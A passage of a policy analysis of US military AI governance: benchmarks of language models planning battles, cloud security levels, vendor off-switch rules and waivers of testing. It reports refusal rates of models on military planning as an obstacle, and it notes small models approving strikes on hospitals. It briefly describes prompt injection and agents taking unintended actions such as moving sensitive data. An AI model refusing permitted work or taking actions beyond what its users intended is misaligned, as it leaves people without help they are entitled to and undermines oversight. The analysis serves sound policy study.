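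NSPM-11 gave agencies the same 120 days to update their purchasing to bring in the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear how that effort fits with the CDAO team's guidelines for evaluating future models. If the new purchasing process is ready before the guidelines, officials may have to choose models without an agreed way to test them.

The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* welcomes this kind of investment because "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Verification also requires staff, which the cuts at the testing office reduced.

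The House Armed Services Committee has proposed sections on both speed and safety for the 2027 defense bill. One is titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework", and another would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### WARBENCH: language models as commanders

University researchers have published some tests of language models on military tasks. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in the role of a tactical commander in January and February 2026. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and weapons, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to remember from its training data. Many of the remaining scenarios involve a legal difficulty, such as human shields or a military target next to a hospital.

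Each model had to write a plan of action. Li and colleagues scored each plan's military quality from 0 to 1, based on the choice of targets, the use of forces, timing and the protection of friendly troops. They gave a second score for legal compliance, which was the share of legal constraints that the model's recommendations complied with. They reported refusals separately, counting them as neither good plans nor violations.

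| Model | Quality in open terrain | Quality in cities | Legal compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.83 | 0.63 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.59 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
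| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model violated about one in twelve legal constraints. Across all models, the most common violation was disproportionate force (38 percent of violations), followed by attacks on protected sites (27 percent). The large commercial models mostly made subtle errors, such as misjudging proportionality when several goals conflicted. The three small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas with no sign of having identified them as protected.

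A vehicle or drone without a network connection may only have room for a small model. Engineers often compress these models further by storing each weight with fewer bits. When Li and colleagues cut Llama 3.2 3B's weights from 16 bits to 4, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent and its quality score from 0.17 to 0.10. The testing manual's instruction to check the effects of compression is worth following.

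Poor information also lowered the models' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 overall with the full scenario, 0.74 with 40 percent of the sentences missing, and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. Contradictory reports had a larger effect, and it scored 0.48 when 40 percent of the data points were replaced with conflicting ones. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict, where a careful officer might have asked for another reconnaissance flight. Writing out their reasoning before answering raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that supported it.

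Three military law experts wrote the checklists, but three of the nine language models under test applied them, which weakens the scoring. Li and colleagues checked this kind of grading against human experts on 27 scenarios. Five models working from the checklists agreed with the experts 88.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 percent without the checklists. With that much error, the 3.5-point gap between Claude and GPT means little, but the gap of more than 35 points between the large models and the small ones is much too wide for grading error to explain.

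### ARMOR 2025: a test of the rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules that bind American troops. Its 519 multiple-choice questions are based on the Defense Department's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on the rules of engagement and the department's ethics regulation. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked them against the sources. The US Office of Naval Research helped pay for the work.

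Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with an average of 95.4 percent across twelve categories. Mistral 7B came last with 81.1 percent. Models were generally weaker on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on rules that apply under clear conditions, such as when a unit may fire.

The high scores are less impressive than they look because each question has only three options and some of the wrong ones are easy to rule out. One question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes an attack illegal and that civilian deaths do not matter, which leaves the proportionality rule as the obvious choice. In WARBENCH, a model has to identify the legal problem by itself while planning a battle. Li and colleagues found that most violations occurred because models failed to identify the constraint, a difficulty that multiple-choice questions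 remove by stating the issue.

Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers could require models to pass ARMOR 2025 before purchase. It would work as a first filter, since a model that fails to recognize the proportionality rule should not be used in a targeting cell. However, a pass would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in an operation, and Johns and colleagues warn against taking strong scores to mean that a model is ready for autonomous use.

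### How often models refuse

Both benchmarks measured how often models refuse military requests, a problem that the disputed "minimal refusal rates" wording in OpenAI's contract documents would have addressed. Refusals were rare in ARMOR 2025. Six models refused at least one question, and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, at nine questions (1.7 percent). Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals. Johns and colleagues had reviewed the questions to avoid violence, so the test probably understates how often models would refuse a soldier's real requests.

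WARBENCH tests models on writing complete battle plans, and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25 of the 136 scenarios. The commercial models all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A commander planning an operation could not easily predict when such a model would refuse to help.

In Li and colleagues' table, the models that refused most also tended to comply best with the law, so their conclusion that refusals are "completely decoupled" from legal compliance is too strong. The pattern is probably because the commercial models are both more capable and more heavily trained to refuse. Their narrower point is better supported. Claude refused less often than GPT or Gemini and still complied more, so fewer refusals need not mean more unlawful advice. However, neither benchmark compared the same model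 with and without its refusal training, which the department would need.

Neither paper covers models released since the winter of 2026, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, and most of the models in ARMOR 2025 are considerably older. Newer models would probably plan better and break fewer rules. Their refusal rates are harder to predict because they depend on each lab's choices. The published scores come from ordinary commercial versions, so they may not apply to models a lab has adapted for classified work.

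Both benchmarks are closer to what the military calls a developmental test than to an operational test. No officer read the models' plans, so the results don't show whether a human would have caught the strike on the hospital or approved it. Staff could rerun tests like these on a new model within days, well inside the 30-day schedule, but finding out what officers do with the answers would take longer.

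## Security and control over the vendor: where defense asks for more

After a model passes its tests, the department still needs an approved place to run it. Frontier models run in large data centers, many of them owned by cloud companies, so the security rules for cloud services determine much of what soldiers can use. Defense has stricter rules than civilian agencies, both for cloud security and for what a vendor can do to its product after delivery.

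### Cloud security levels

Civilian agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Its traditional levels are Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach or outage would do. The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP with its own impact levels. It uses levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, having merged levels 1 and 3 into the others.

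| Level | Information | Who may run the service | Connection and separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Unclassified civilian data | Screened staff, with no general citizenship rule | Usually the internet; often shares hardware with private customers |
| Impact Level 2 | Public or low-sensitivity data | Much the same | The internet |
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as medical records | US persons with background checks | The military's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway |
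| Impact Level 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | US persons with background checks | The same gateway, on hardware normally kept apart from private customers |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens with a Secret clearance | The military's Secret network, on hardware kept apart from unclassified systems |

At Impact Level 4 and above, data must generally stay in the United States, in its territories or on the department's premises. Top Secret systems are outside this scale and have separate rules.

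Claude was authorized for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to a 2026 Northern District of California order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. These are the highest levels for unclassified work.

In NSPM-12, the White House requires national security systems to meet or exceed the civilian cybersecurity standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise.

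### Running a large model on a closed network

Suppose Army analysts want a new language model on the Secret network. The model must run on servers with advanced chips inside an approved facility, so the analysts cannot use ordinary commercial capacity when demand is high. The model also cannot search the public web or call the lab's servers, so any feature that depends on them will not work until someone builds a substitute inside the network.

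Staff have to bring in the weights and every later update through an approved transfer. This may involve a cross-domain solution, equipment that controls what passes between networks of different classification. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests these products and, under NSPM-12, sets their requirements through the committee.

Support is also slower. If the model garbles an intelligence report, the engineers who trained it may not have the clearance to read the report. A cleared colleague then has to reproduce the fault with an unclassified example or fix it on site. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the Top Secret facility clearance that let it support classified projects, according to the Northern District of California. A company does not have to repeat that vetting for each new model, but a lab without a clearance cannot meet the department's 30-day target for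 deploying new models on classified networks.

An old model on a closed network is stable, and testers know its faults. It also keeps any security flaw that the lab has since fixed in the public version. The government is trying to shorten the delay in updates by expanding classified computing. NSPM-11 calls for a roadmap that includes high-security AI computing facilities, and NSPM-12 orders a related report on cloud services for civilian agencies at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

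### The security framework Congress ordered

Cloud authorization mostly protects the systems on which the government runs a model, but a thief could steal the weights from the lab. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to write a security framework that also covers contractors. The framework applies to AI the department acquires and to the components of that AI, including source code, weights, training data and the software used to evaluate the model.

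The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its requirements depend on how much damage theft or tampering would do. For the most capable systems, contractors would have to provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". If the department buys the same model a lab sells to the public, the lab's own copy of the weights could plausibly need that protection, which would also benefit commercial customers. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer choose its own security standard.

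The law covers companies with a contract "or other agreement", which seems to include other transaction agreements. Congress expects the department to impose the rules by amending the defense supplement or by "similar action". The supplement does not automatically bind other transaction agreements, so the department would need to write the security terms into them separately.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a companion policy for the department's own AI. The policy must address AI-specific attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads) and model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers). It was due in June 2026. Section 1513 sets no deadline for its framework, only for a status update to Congress in the same month.

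The law also requires the department to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, given Hegseth's January memo, and urge Congress to check that the department weighs the two rigorously.

Congress wanted the department to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. The program's second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required many companies to pass an outside assessment. The department suspended that phase in August and left the first phase's self-assessments in place, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). A lab's assurance that it guards its weights is much less reliable if no outsider checks it. Officials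 were still reviewing industry's comments in September, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

The 2026 defense law restricts contractors from using AI made by the Chinese lab DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, in work for defense and intelligence agencies. The ban also covers AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and from firms that High Flyer has funded, according to *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields. A subcontractor may therefore have to find out who funded a model's developer before using the model, even for routine work such as drafting a maintenance manual.

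A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require much more disclosure (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to tell the Defense Department who has access to their weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted on their own, and confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days, while SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

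### Help for the labs

The government can also help labs with their security. NSPM-11 told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies by October 3, 2026. The White House lists several kinds of help they may offer:

- intelligence about hackers who target the labs
- joint red-teaming, in which experts attack a model or its network to find weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
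- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers

The partnerships are also meant to counter "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that a lab cannot find out, so this exchange could improve security for civilian customers too. But a lab can decline to take part, and the memorandum does not require a company to fix the flaws a red team finds.

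A joint strategy with baseline AI security practices for national security agencies was due the same day, and four White House officials were to review it before publication. On October 20 the NSA (2026) and other agencies released ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions its user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into another system. The guidance is partly for people who protect national security systems, but it is voluntary, so it does not replace a baseline that agencies must follow.

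### NSPM-11 and the vendor's off switch

The biggest difference from the civilian rules is control after delivery. M-25-22 encourages civilian agencies to set terms for updates. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system soldiers depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

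The rule concerns what a vendor could do, so a promise never to use an off switch may not be enough. The phrase about approval is also ambiguous. It may apply only to modifications, in which case a vendor could not keep an off switch even with permission. The White House fact sheet instead applies "prior approval" to disabling and degrading a system as well. Under the stricter reading, the rule might prohibit even filters that the vendor runs and the government has accepted, such as those OpenAI says it controls.

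The rule protects soldiers from losing a tool during a mission. A medical team, for example, might use a hosted model to talk to wounded villagers. If the vendor suspends the account over a suspected violation, or an overnight update makes the model refuse questions about gunshot wounds, patients could die before anyone fixes the problem. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June cut off every customer at once, although a government order caused that shutdown.

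Experts interviewed for *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) said the rule grew out of the dispute with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government had accused the company of seeking "an operational veto" and warned that its software could contain restrictions officials did not know about.

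The evidence for an actual off switch was weak. The Northern District of California found that by August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate decision, made under a different law, to exclude Claude from the Department of War's supply chain (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

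Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that opinion, had said at the hearing that even without a kill switch, "The model is unpredictable", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That is a fair worry, but it applies to every lab's models, and only testing and monitoring can address it, not a ban on off switches.

### Slower fixes and less protection against misuse

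The approval rule can delay urgent repairs. Suppose a lab discovers that a hidden sentence in a document can make its model leak other files. It could fix its commercial service the same afternoon, but to fix a model on a military network, it would have to explain the change, get approval, transfer the update and wait for tests. If that took three weeks, an enemy who knew the trick could keep using it until the fix was in place.

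Installing every fix immediately would also be risky. A military team repairing a network during a cyberattack could reasonably want to postpone an update like Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, which flagged more harmless coding requests. NSPM-11 lets the government make that choice, but it does not define a "material" change or set a time limit for a decision. A cautious vendor might submit every small correction and overwhelm the officials who approve them.

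The effect on misuse is harder to repair. On a commercial service, the lab can watch for dangerous requests and step in. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, much of this was missing from Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users. Its monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. The company's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was purely contractual. If an analyst had used the model to compile files on protesters, Anthropic would probably not have known.

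Claude Gov worked this way before NSPM-11, so the rule changes little for a model whose weights are already on a closed network. It matters more for cloud services where the vendor still runs filters or manages accounts. The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, even if they are only subcontractors. A lab that twice suspended a military account over suspected misuse would take a serious commercial risk.

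Supporters can answer that elected leaders and commanders should control military operations, and that a company cannot judge a classified mission from a few suspicious prompts. Both are good reasons to deny a vendor the power to halt an operation, but they leave open who will notice when the misuse comes from inside the chain of command.

NSPM-11's "controllability" requirement means someone must be able to correct or stop a system. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, writes for CFR that a system should be "severable the moment it goes wrong". If the vendor cannot do this, the department needs its own staff to monitor the model, with the authority to switch it off.

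### Replaceable models and approved updates

If the department can swap one model for another, it depends less on any single vendor. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design in which commercial models only analyze information and produce options. Government-owned software sends tasks to the models, converts their answers into a common format, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requires a person to approve any consequential action. The government decides when to change versions, can return to an old one, and can operate in a reduced mode if no suitable model is available.

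Wei and Shu suggest that buyers test whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. This test is useful and applies equally well to a hospital. But their design is conceptual and they have not tried it. They also keep some of its methods secret, so nobody else can check how well it would work.

Swapping models is also harder than the design implies. The large models in WARBENCH differed noticeably in legal compliance, so a replacement could recommend more unlawful strikes even if it accepts the same inputs and produces plans in the same format. The department would have to test and authorize each replacement in advance, and pay for the computing power to run it.

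The department's own experience suggests that it could not switch models quickly in 2026. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, but in the autumn the department was still preparing to move the last classified work to other models. The lawsuits may have contributed to the delay. Vincent notes that in May the department reached agreements with eight other companies to put AI on its classified networks, so it should have more substitutes next time.

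Models with openly published weights offer another kind of protection, because no outsider can switch off a copy on the department's own servers. The law firm Ward & Berry warns in *Harden It or Ship It?* that such models fit poorly with NSPM-11 because anyone can modify and redistribute them. The problem seems manageable for a copy already in use, since changes made elsewhere do not affect it. The department would still need to check that its copy was genuine and free of backdoors.

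Whichever model it uses, the department needs a fast way to approve updates. Ward & Berry expect agencies to rely on familiar security controls, such as records of every change and limits on who can make one. A contract could add a separate process for urgent fixes. The lab would digitally sign the update, government staff would test it on a spare copy of the system, and a named official would have perhaps 48 hours to accept or reject it. Staff would keep the old version ready in case the new one failed.

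NSPM-12 gives the NSA's director a stronger power for emergencies. If a serious threat to a national security system emerges, the director can order an agency to take any lawful action to protect the system, even if a contractor runs it. A lab that found a dangerous flaw in a model could alert the NSA, which could order every affected agency to install the fix or disconnect the model.

Misuse needs a different arrangement, because the agency that approves updates may also employ the person misusing the model. One option is to let a few of the lab's cleared staff see risk scores and report suspicious patterns to an inspector general, without the power to interrupt the service. This would be compatible with NSPM-11, which restricts a vendor's ability to disable or change a system but not to observe it. Secrecy rules would still limit what those staff could see and whom they could tell.

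## Waivers for operational need

US officials can waive many of the rules on testing and reviewing AI if they think following them would do more harm than good. For example, a flood or an attack may not leave time for a four-month trial. The civilian and defense exceptions differ a lot in who can grant them and on what conditions.

| Exception | Who grants it | Ground | Time limit | Substitute protection | Who gets notice |
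|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian waiver (M-25-21) | The agency's chief AI officer | The practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | None, but the officer must recertify it every year | None required beyond a written risk assessment | OMB within 30 days; the public, through a summary |
| Civilian pilot exemption (M-25-21) | The agency's chief AI officer | The pilot is limited in scale and duration | No fixed number of months | The minimum practices where practicable; a chance to opt out when possible | The agency's own central records |
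| Waiver of the senior weapons review (Directive 3000.09) | The deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | None | None added, but testing and legal review still apply | The congressional defense committees within 30 days |
| Barrier Removal Board waiver | The board | A requirement slows the delivery of AI | None reported | None reported | No outside notice reported |
| Vendor exception (NSPM-11) | The agency, through a process its head sets up | Keeping the vendor is necessary for national security | One year | Risk mitigation and enhanced oversight | Two White House advisers within 30 days |

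### Civilian waivers

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific AI application, but not for a whole category, such as all of an agency's fraud models. The officer has to write a risk assessment specific to that system and its setting, and cannot delegate the decision. If the setting changes significantly, the officer has to reassess the waiver. The officer must also report the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB.

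OMB does not have to approve the waiver, and the official who grants it is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The main check is public reporting. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires this even for AI uses that an agency keeps out of its public inventory. The agency must publish how many of those uses have a waiver and how many practices it waived for each.

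Agencies seem to have used very few waivers. When FedScoop checked in April 2026, most inventories did not mention any, and the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with one in use. It had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department listed the tool as not high-impact, and such tools do not need a waiver.

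The low number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies follow the rules, because classifying a use as not high-impact is often easier than getting a waiver. A waiver removes only particular practices and needs a new certification every year, while that classification removes all of them at once, and agencies have often used it. OPM's hiring memo may further reduce the need for waivers, because it also treats quality control before a job offer as probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

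Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. Some agencies have added their own limits on waivers. The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

The Department of Homeland Security's updated AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). One of those prohibitions covers improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the officer can waive a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling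 Congress or the public, and without an expiration date.

The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. If the officer waived one of M-25-21's minimum practices, the department would presumably still have to report it to OMB and publish a summary. But M-25-21's reporting duty covers only those practices, so it would not apply to a waiver of the ban on large-scale monitoring, which is Homeland Security's own rule. Bowman's criticism is therefore strongest for the uses that the department itself chose to prohibit.

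In September, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and try to identify criminal or fraudulent behavior before it happens. ICE told Wilkinson that its use of AI is subject to the governance rules and that it will check any AI the contractor uses against the directive. There is no public sign that the chief AI officer has waived a prohibition for this contract or any other.

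### Waiving the senior review of a weapon

The waiver in Directive 3000.09 is harder to get. Only the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official, can grant it, and only the four senior officials who take part in the reviews can request it.

The U.S. Department of Defense lets the deputy secretary waive the two senior reviews, but the directive's separate sections on testing and legal review still apply. A drone fielded under a waiver should therefore have gone through realistic trials and a lawyer's review. Senior officials would not have checked whether the trials were good enough or whether commanders could really exercise judgment over the weapon.

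The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require officials to carry out the missed review after the emergency ends. A drone rushed to a border crisis could therefore stay in use for years without that review.

Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

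Requiring the department to state a duration is useful because someone there has to choose an end date, and the committees can ask about it later. But the committees cannot block the waiver, and they may not hear of it until the weapon has been in combat for weeks. The law does not require the department to publish the notice.

Outsiders know almost nothing about how often deputy secretaries have waived the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the Defense Department created the review, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it. The outlet wrote that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or every weapon that did had received a waiver. The first explanation seems likelier because the exemptions cover so many weapons, but the department has not published figures that would confirm this.

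The notices will also give an incomplete picture of how many weapons go without a senior review. If the department's revision of the directive exempts more weapons, fewer will need waivers, so the committees will receive fewer notices even though fewer weapons get that review.

### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy created a much broader waiver power. Its Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

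The board's power to waive "non-statutory" requirements is broad. It cannot waive the rules on military AI that Congress wrote into law, such as the duty to assess major AI systems by 2028. But the department wrote both the manual on testing AI and Directive 3000.09, so on a literal reading the board could waive the detailed test procedures for a model that labels vehicles, or even the senior review of an autonomous weapon. It presumably could not waive M-25-21, because that comes from the White House.

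If the board waived the senior review, Congress might not hear about it. The notification law applies to waivers "under" Directive 3000.09, and the directive gives only the deputy secretary the power to waive. The department's lawyers could argue that a waiver by the board comes from Hegseth's memo, so the notification law doesn't cover it. That reading would defeat the purpose of the notice, and Congress could prevent it by amending the law to cover any waiver *of* the directive's requirements, whoever grants it.

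The ground for a waiver is also very loose. An urgent military need is at least unusual, but almost every requirement, even a two-day test, delays delivery. The board therefore has to decide for itself which delays are worth accepting, and the department does not seem to have published any of the board's decisions.

### Faster routes that need no waiver

Some programs get less scrutiny without a waiver because the department buys their equipment through a faster route. Most middle-tier programs, for example, are not on the independent testing office's oversight list. No official has to state an urgent need for each program, and the law on Directive 3000.09 waivers does not require the department to tell Congress about these programs.

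For weapons, the directive requires realistic testing on every acquisition route, which is meant to limit this effect, but it does not set how long the trials must last. A program manager who has to deliver in six months can plan a shorter trial than one who has three years and still call it realistic, and the independent office may not be involved to dispute that.

The pressure to shorten approvals is strongest for weapons that shoot down drones. Hegseth issued a directive on them in October 2026, and a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ..." (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version, issued in November, is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for both buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues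 ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Many counter-drone weapons would not need a waiver of the senior review, because supervised weapons that defend bases are usually exempt from it. Much of the delay that frustrates commanders must therefore come from other approvals, which a waiver under Directive 3000.09 would not speed up.

### Keeping a vendor the rules would remove

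The exceptions in NSPM-11 instead let an agency keep using a company's AI when the memorandum would otherwise require the agency to end the contract.

The White House directs national security agencies to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's four pillars. An agency can terminate for default, when the contractor has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. A default termination is much worse for the company because it goes on its record. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a prime contractor may have to remove a lab's model from its product even if the prime has done nothing wrong.

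According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the rule targets AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". That is probably the main purpose, but none of the pillars mentions usage policies, although one forbids vendors from being able to block or degrade a system. A company that asked for limits, failed to get them and then sold on the government's terms would not obviously show a pattern of bad conduct, but one that kept delivering unreliable models might, because reliability is part of the assurance pillar.

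Tillipman told Freedberg that the government clearly wants to be able to remove contractors more easily. Tillipman was waiting to see what the rule "looks like in a clause". Until agencies write such clauses, they have to rely on the termination rights already in each contract.

An agency can make an exception where the relationship is necessary to "responsibly steward" national security. The memorandum's examples include operational imperatives, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. The head of the agency must personally report each exception to the president's advisers on national security and on science and technology. Each exception can last at most a year, and the memorandum does not specify whether the agency can then grant another.

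The National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos is the only publicly discussed candidate for the exception. Freedberg describes it as the kind of pressing need that the exception allows, but it is unclear whether anyone has signed a formal exception for it.

The exception that lets an agency keep a disfavored vendor has the strictest conditions in the table. The agency has to reduce the risk, increase oversight and set an end date within a year. The deputy secretary can let an autonomous weapon skip its senior reviews without meeting any of these conditions. It would make more sense to apply the same conditions to both exceptions, since an unreviewed weapon can kill the wrong people even if its vendor is cooperative.

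### The same model in a flood and in a firefight

Suppose a company sells a model that correctly labels 97 out of 100 vehicles in drone video shot in dry weather. After a river floods, a civilian disaster agency wants to use the model to find cars trapped in the water. The labels will largely determine where the rescue boats go, so the use is high-impact.

Staff can test the model on old flood footage in an afternoon. The impact assessment and its independent review might take three weeks, and drivers could drown in the meantime. The chief AI officer can waive the assessment for this use on the ground that waiting would increase the overall risk to safety. The officer writes down the reasons, reports them to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary. If the agency still wants to rely on the waiver a year later, the officer must certify that it is still valid.

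The officer could instead certify a short pilot in one county. That would exempt the model from all the minimum practices, though staff would still have to follow the practicable ones, which would surely include the afternoon of testing. People should also be able to opt out "when possible", but that would hardly be possible for a driver on the roof of a car.

In the same week, an army unit abroad comes under rocket fire and buys the same model to find the trucks that launch the rockets. The civilian rules do not apply because the model is now part of a national security system. Which defense rules apply depends on what the unit does with the labels.

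If analysts look at the labels and an officer picks the targets, there is no senior review to waive. The manual on testing AI still calls for a trial with typical users in realistic conditions. The Barrier Removal Board could waive that, but it meets monthly, so a unit under fire might wait weeks for a decision. A small purchase would probably not be on the testing office's oversight list, and if it weren't, the unit could depart from the manual without that office's approval. The model could be in use within days, and the department would not have to tell anyone outside it that the trial had been cut short.

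If the unit puts the model on an armed drone that attacks any launcher it finds, the weapon is autonomous and needs both senior reviews. One of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews. The services must still test the drone and have lawyers review it, and the defense committees must get a notice within 30 days.

The public should be able to read online why the disaster agency skipped its assessment. A few members of Congress and their staff should learn about the armed drone. The analysts' tool could go unreported, even though an officer could order a strike on a bus and its passengers because the tool mislabeled the bus as a launcher. The only real safeguard may be an officer who doubts the label and has time to look at the video.

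### Speed and substitute safeguards

Tillipman criticizes the department's January strategy for letting officials waive safeguards without adding compensating controls, which are other measures that reduce the same risk. If the army unit had to skip its trial, for instance, a second analyst could check every label before anyone ordered a strike. Tillipman also argues that the power to waive is growing while the acquisition workforce, whose judgment should limit it, is shrinking through retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

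Supporters of faster fielding make the serious counterargument that delay also kills people. The January memo argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". Enemy drones change quickly, so a detector that arrives after a long approval may be designed for last year's drones. Soldiers who have no detector remain at risk while they wait for the approval.

The case for waiving a full trial depends heavily on the risk of a hidden fault. In an invented example, a new counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month and a full trial takes four months, so eight soldiers would die during the wait. The gun also has a one in ten chance of a hidden fault that would kill 30 people, for example by making it fire on a friendly helicopter. The expected loss from that fault is three lives, so fielding the gun at once is better than waiting for the full trial.

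But a two-week trial that catches half of such faults would be better still. The delay would lead to one death, but the trial would prevent 1.5 on average. If the chance of the fault were one in three, fielding the gun untested would lead to ten deaths on average, and even the full trial would be better. Nobody knows the real chance for an untested gun, which is why a short trial is so valuable. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg that he is "all for speed", but that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

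Tillipman's criticism is weaker against the waiver in Directive 3000.09, which requires an urgent need and leaves testing and legal review in place. Those are substantial protections if the services carry them out properly. The argument from delay also fits this waiver well, but it is much weaker for the Barrier Removal Board, which can act without an emergency. The board could drop a test for a chatbot that drafts memos, where a month's delay would probably not kill anyone, or for targeting software in peacetime, when there is time to finish the trial.

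Most compensating controls would not slow the response to a real emergency much. A deputy secretary who waives the review of an armed drone could limit it to an area without civilians, require a log of every attack, and require the normal review to continue while soldiers use the drone. The waiver could expire after 60 days unless the deputy secretary renewed it. An expiry date would also help with the staffing problem, because if nobody had time to finish the review, either the drone would come out of service or a senior official would have to take responsibility for keeping it in use.

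## Contract terms on permitted use and the Anthropic dispute

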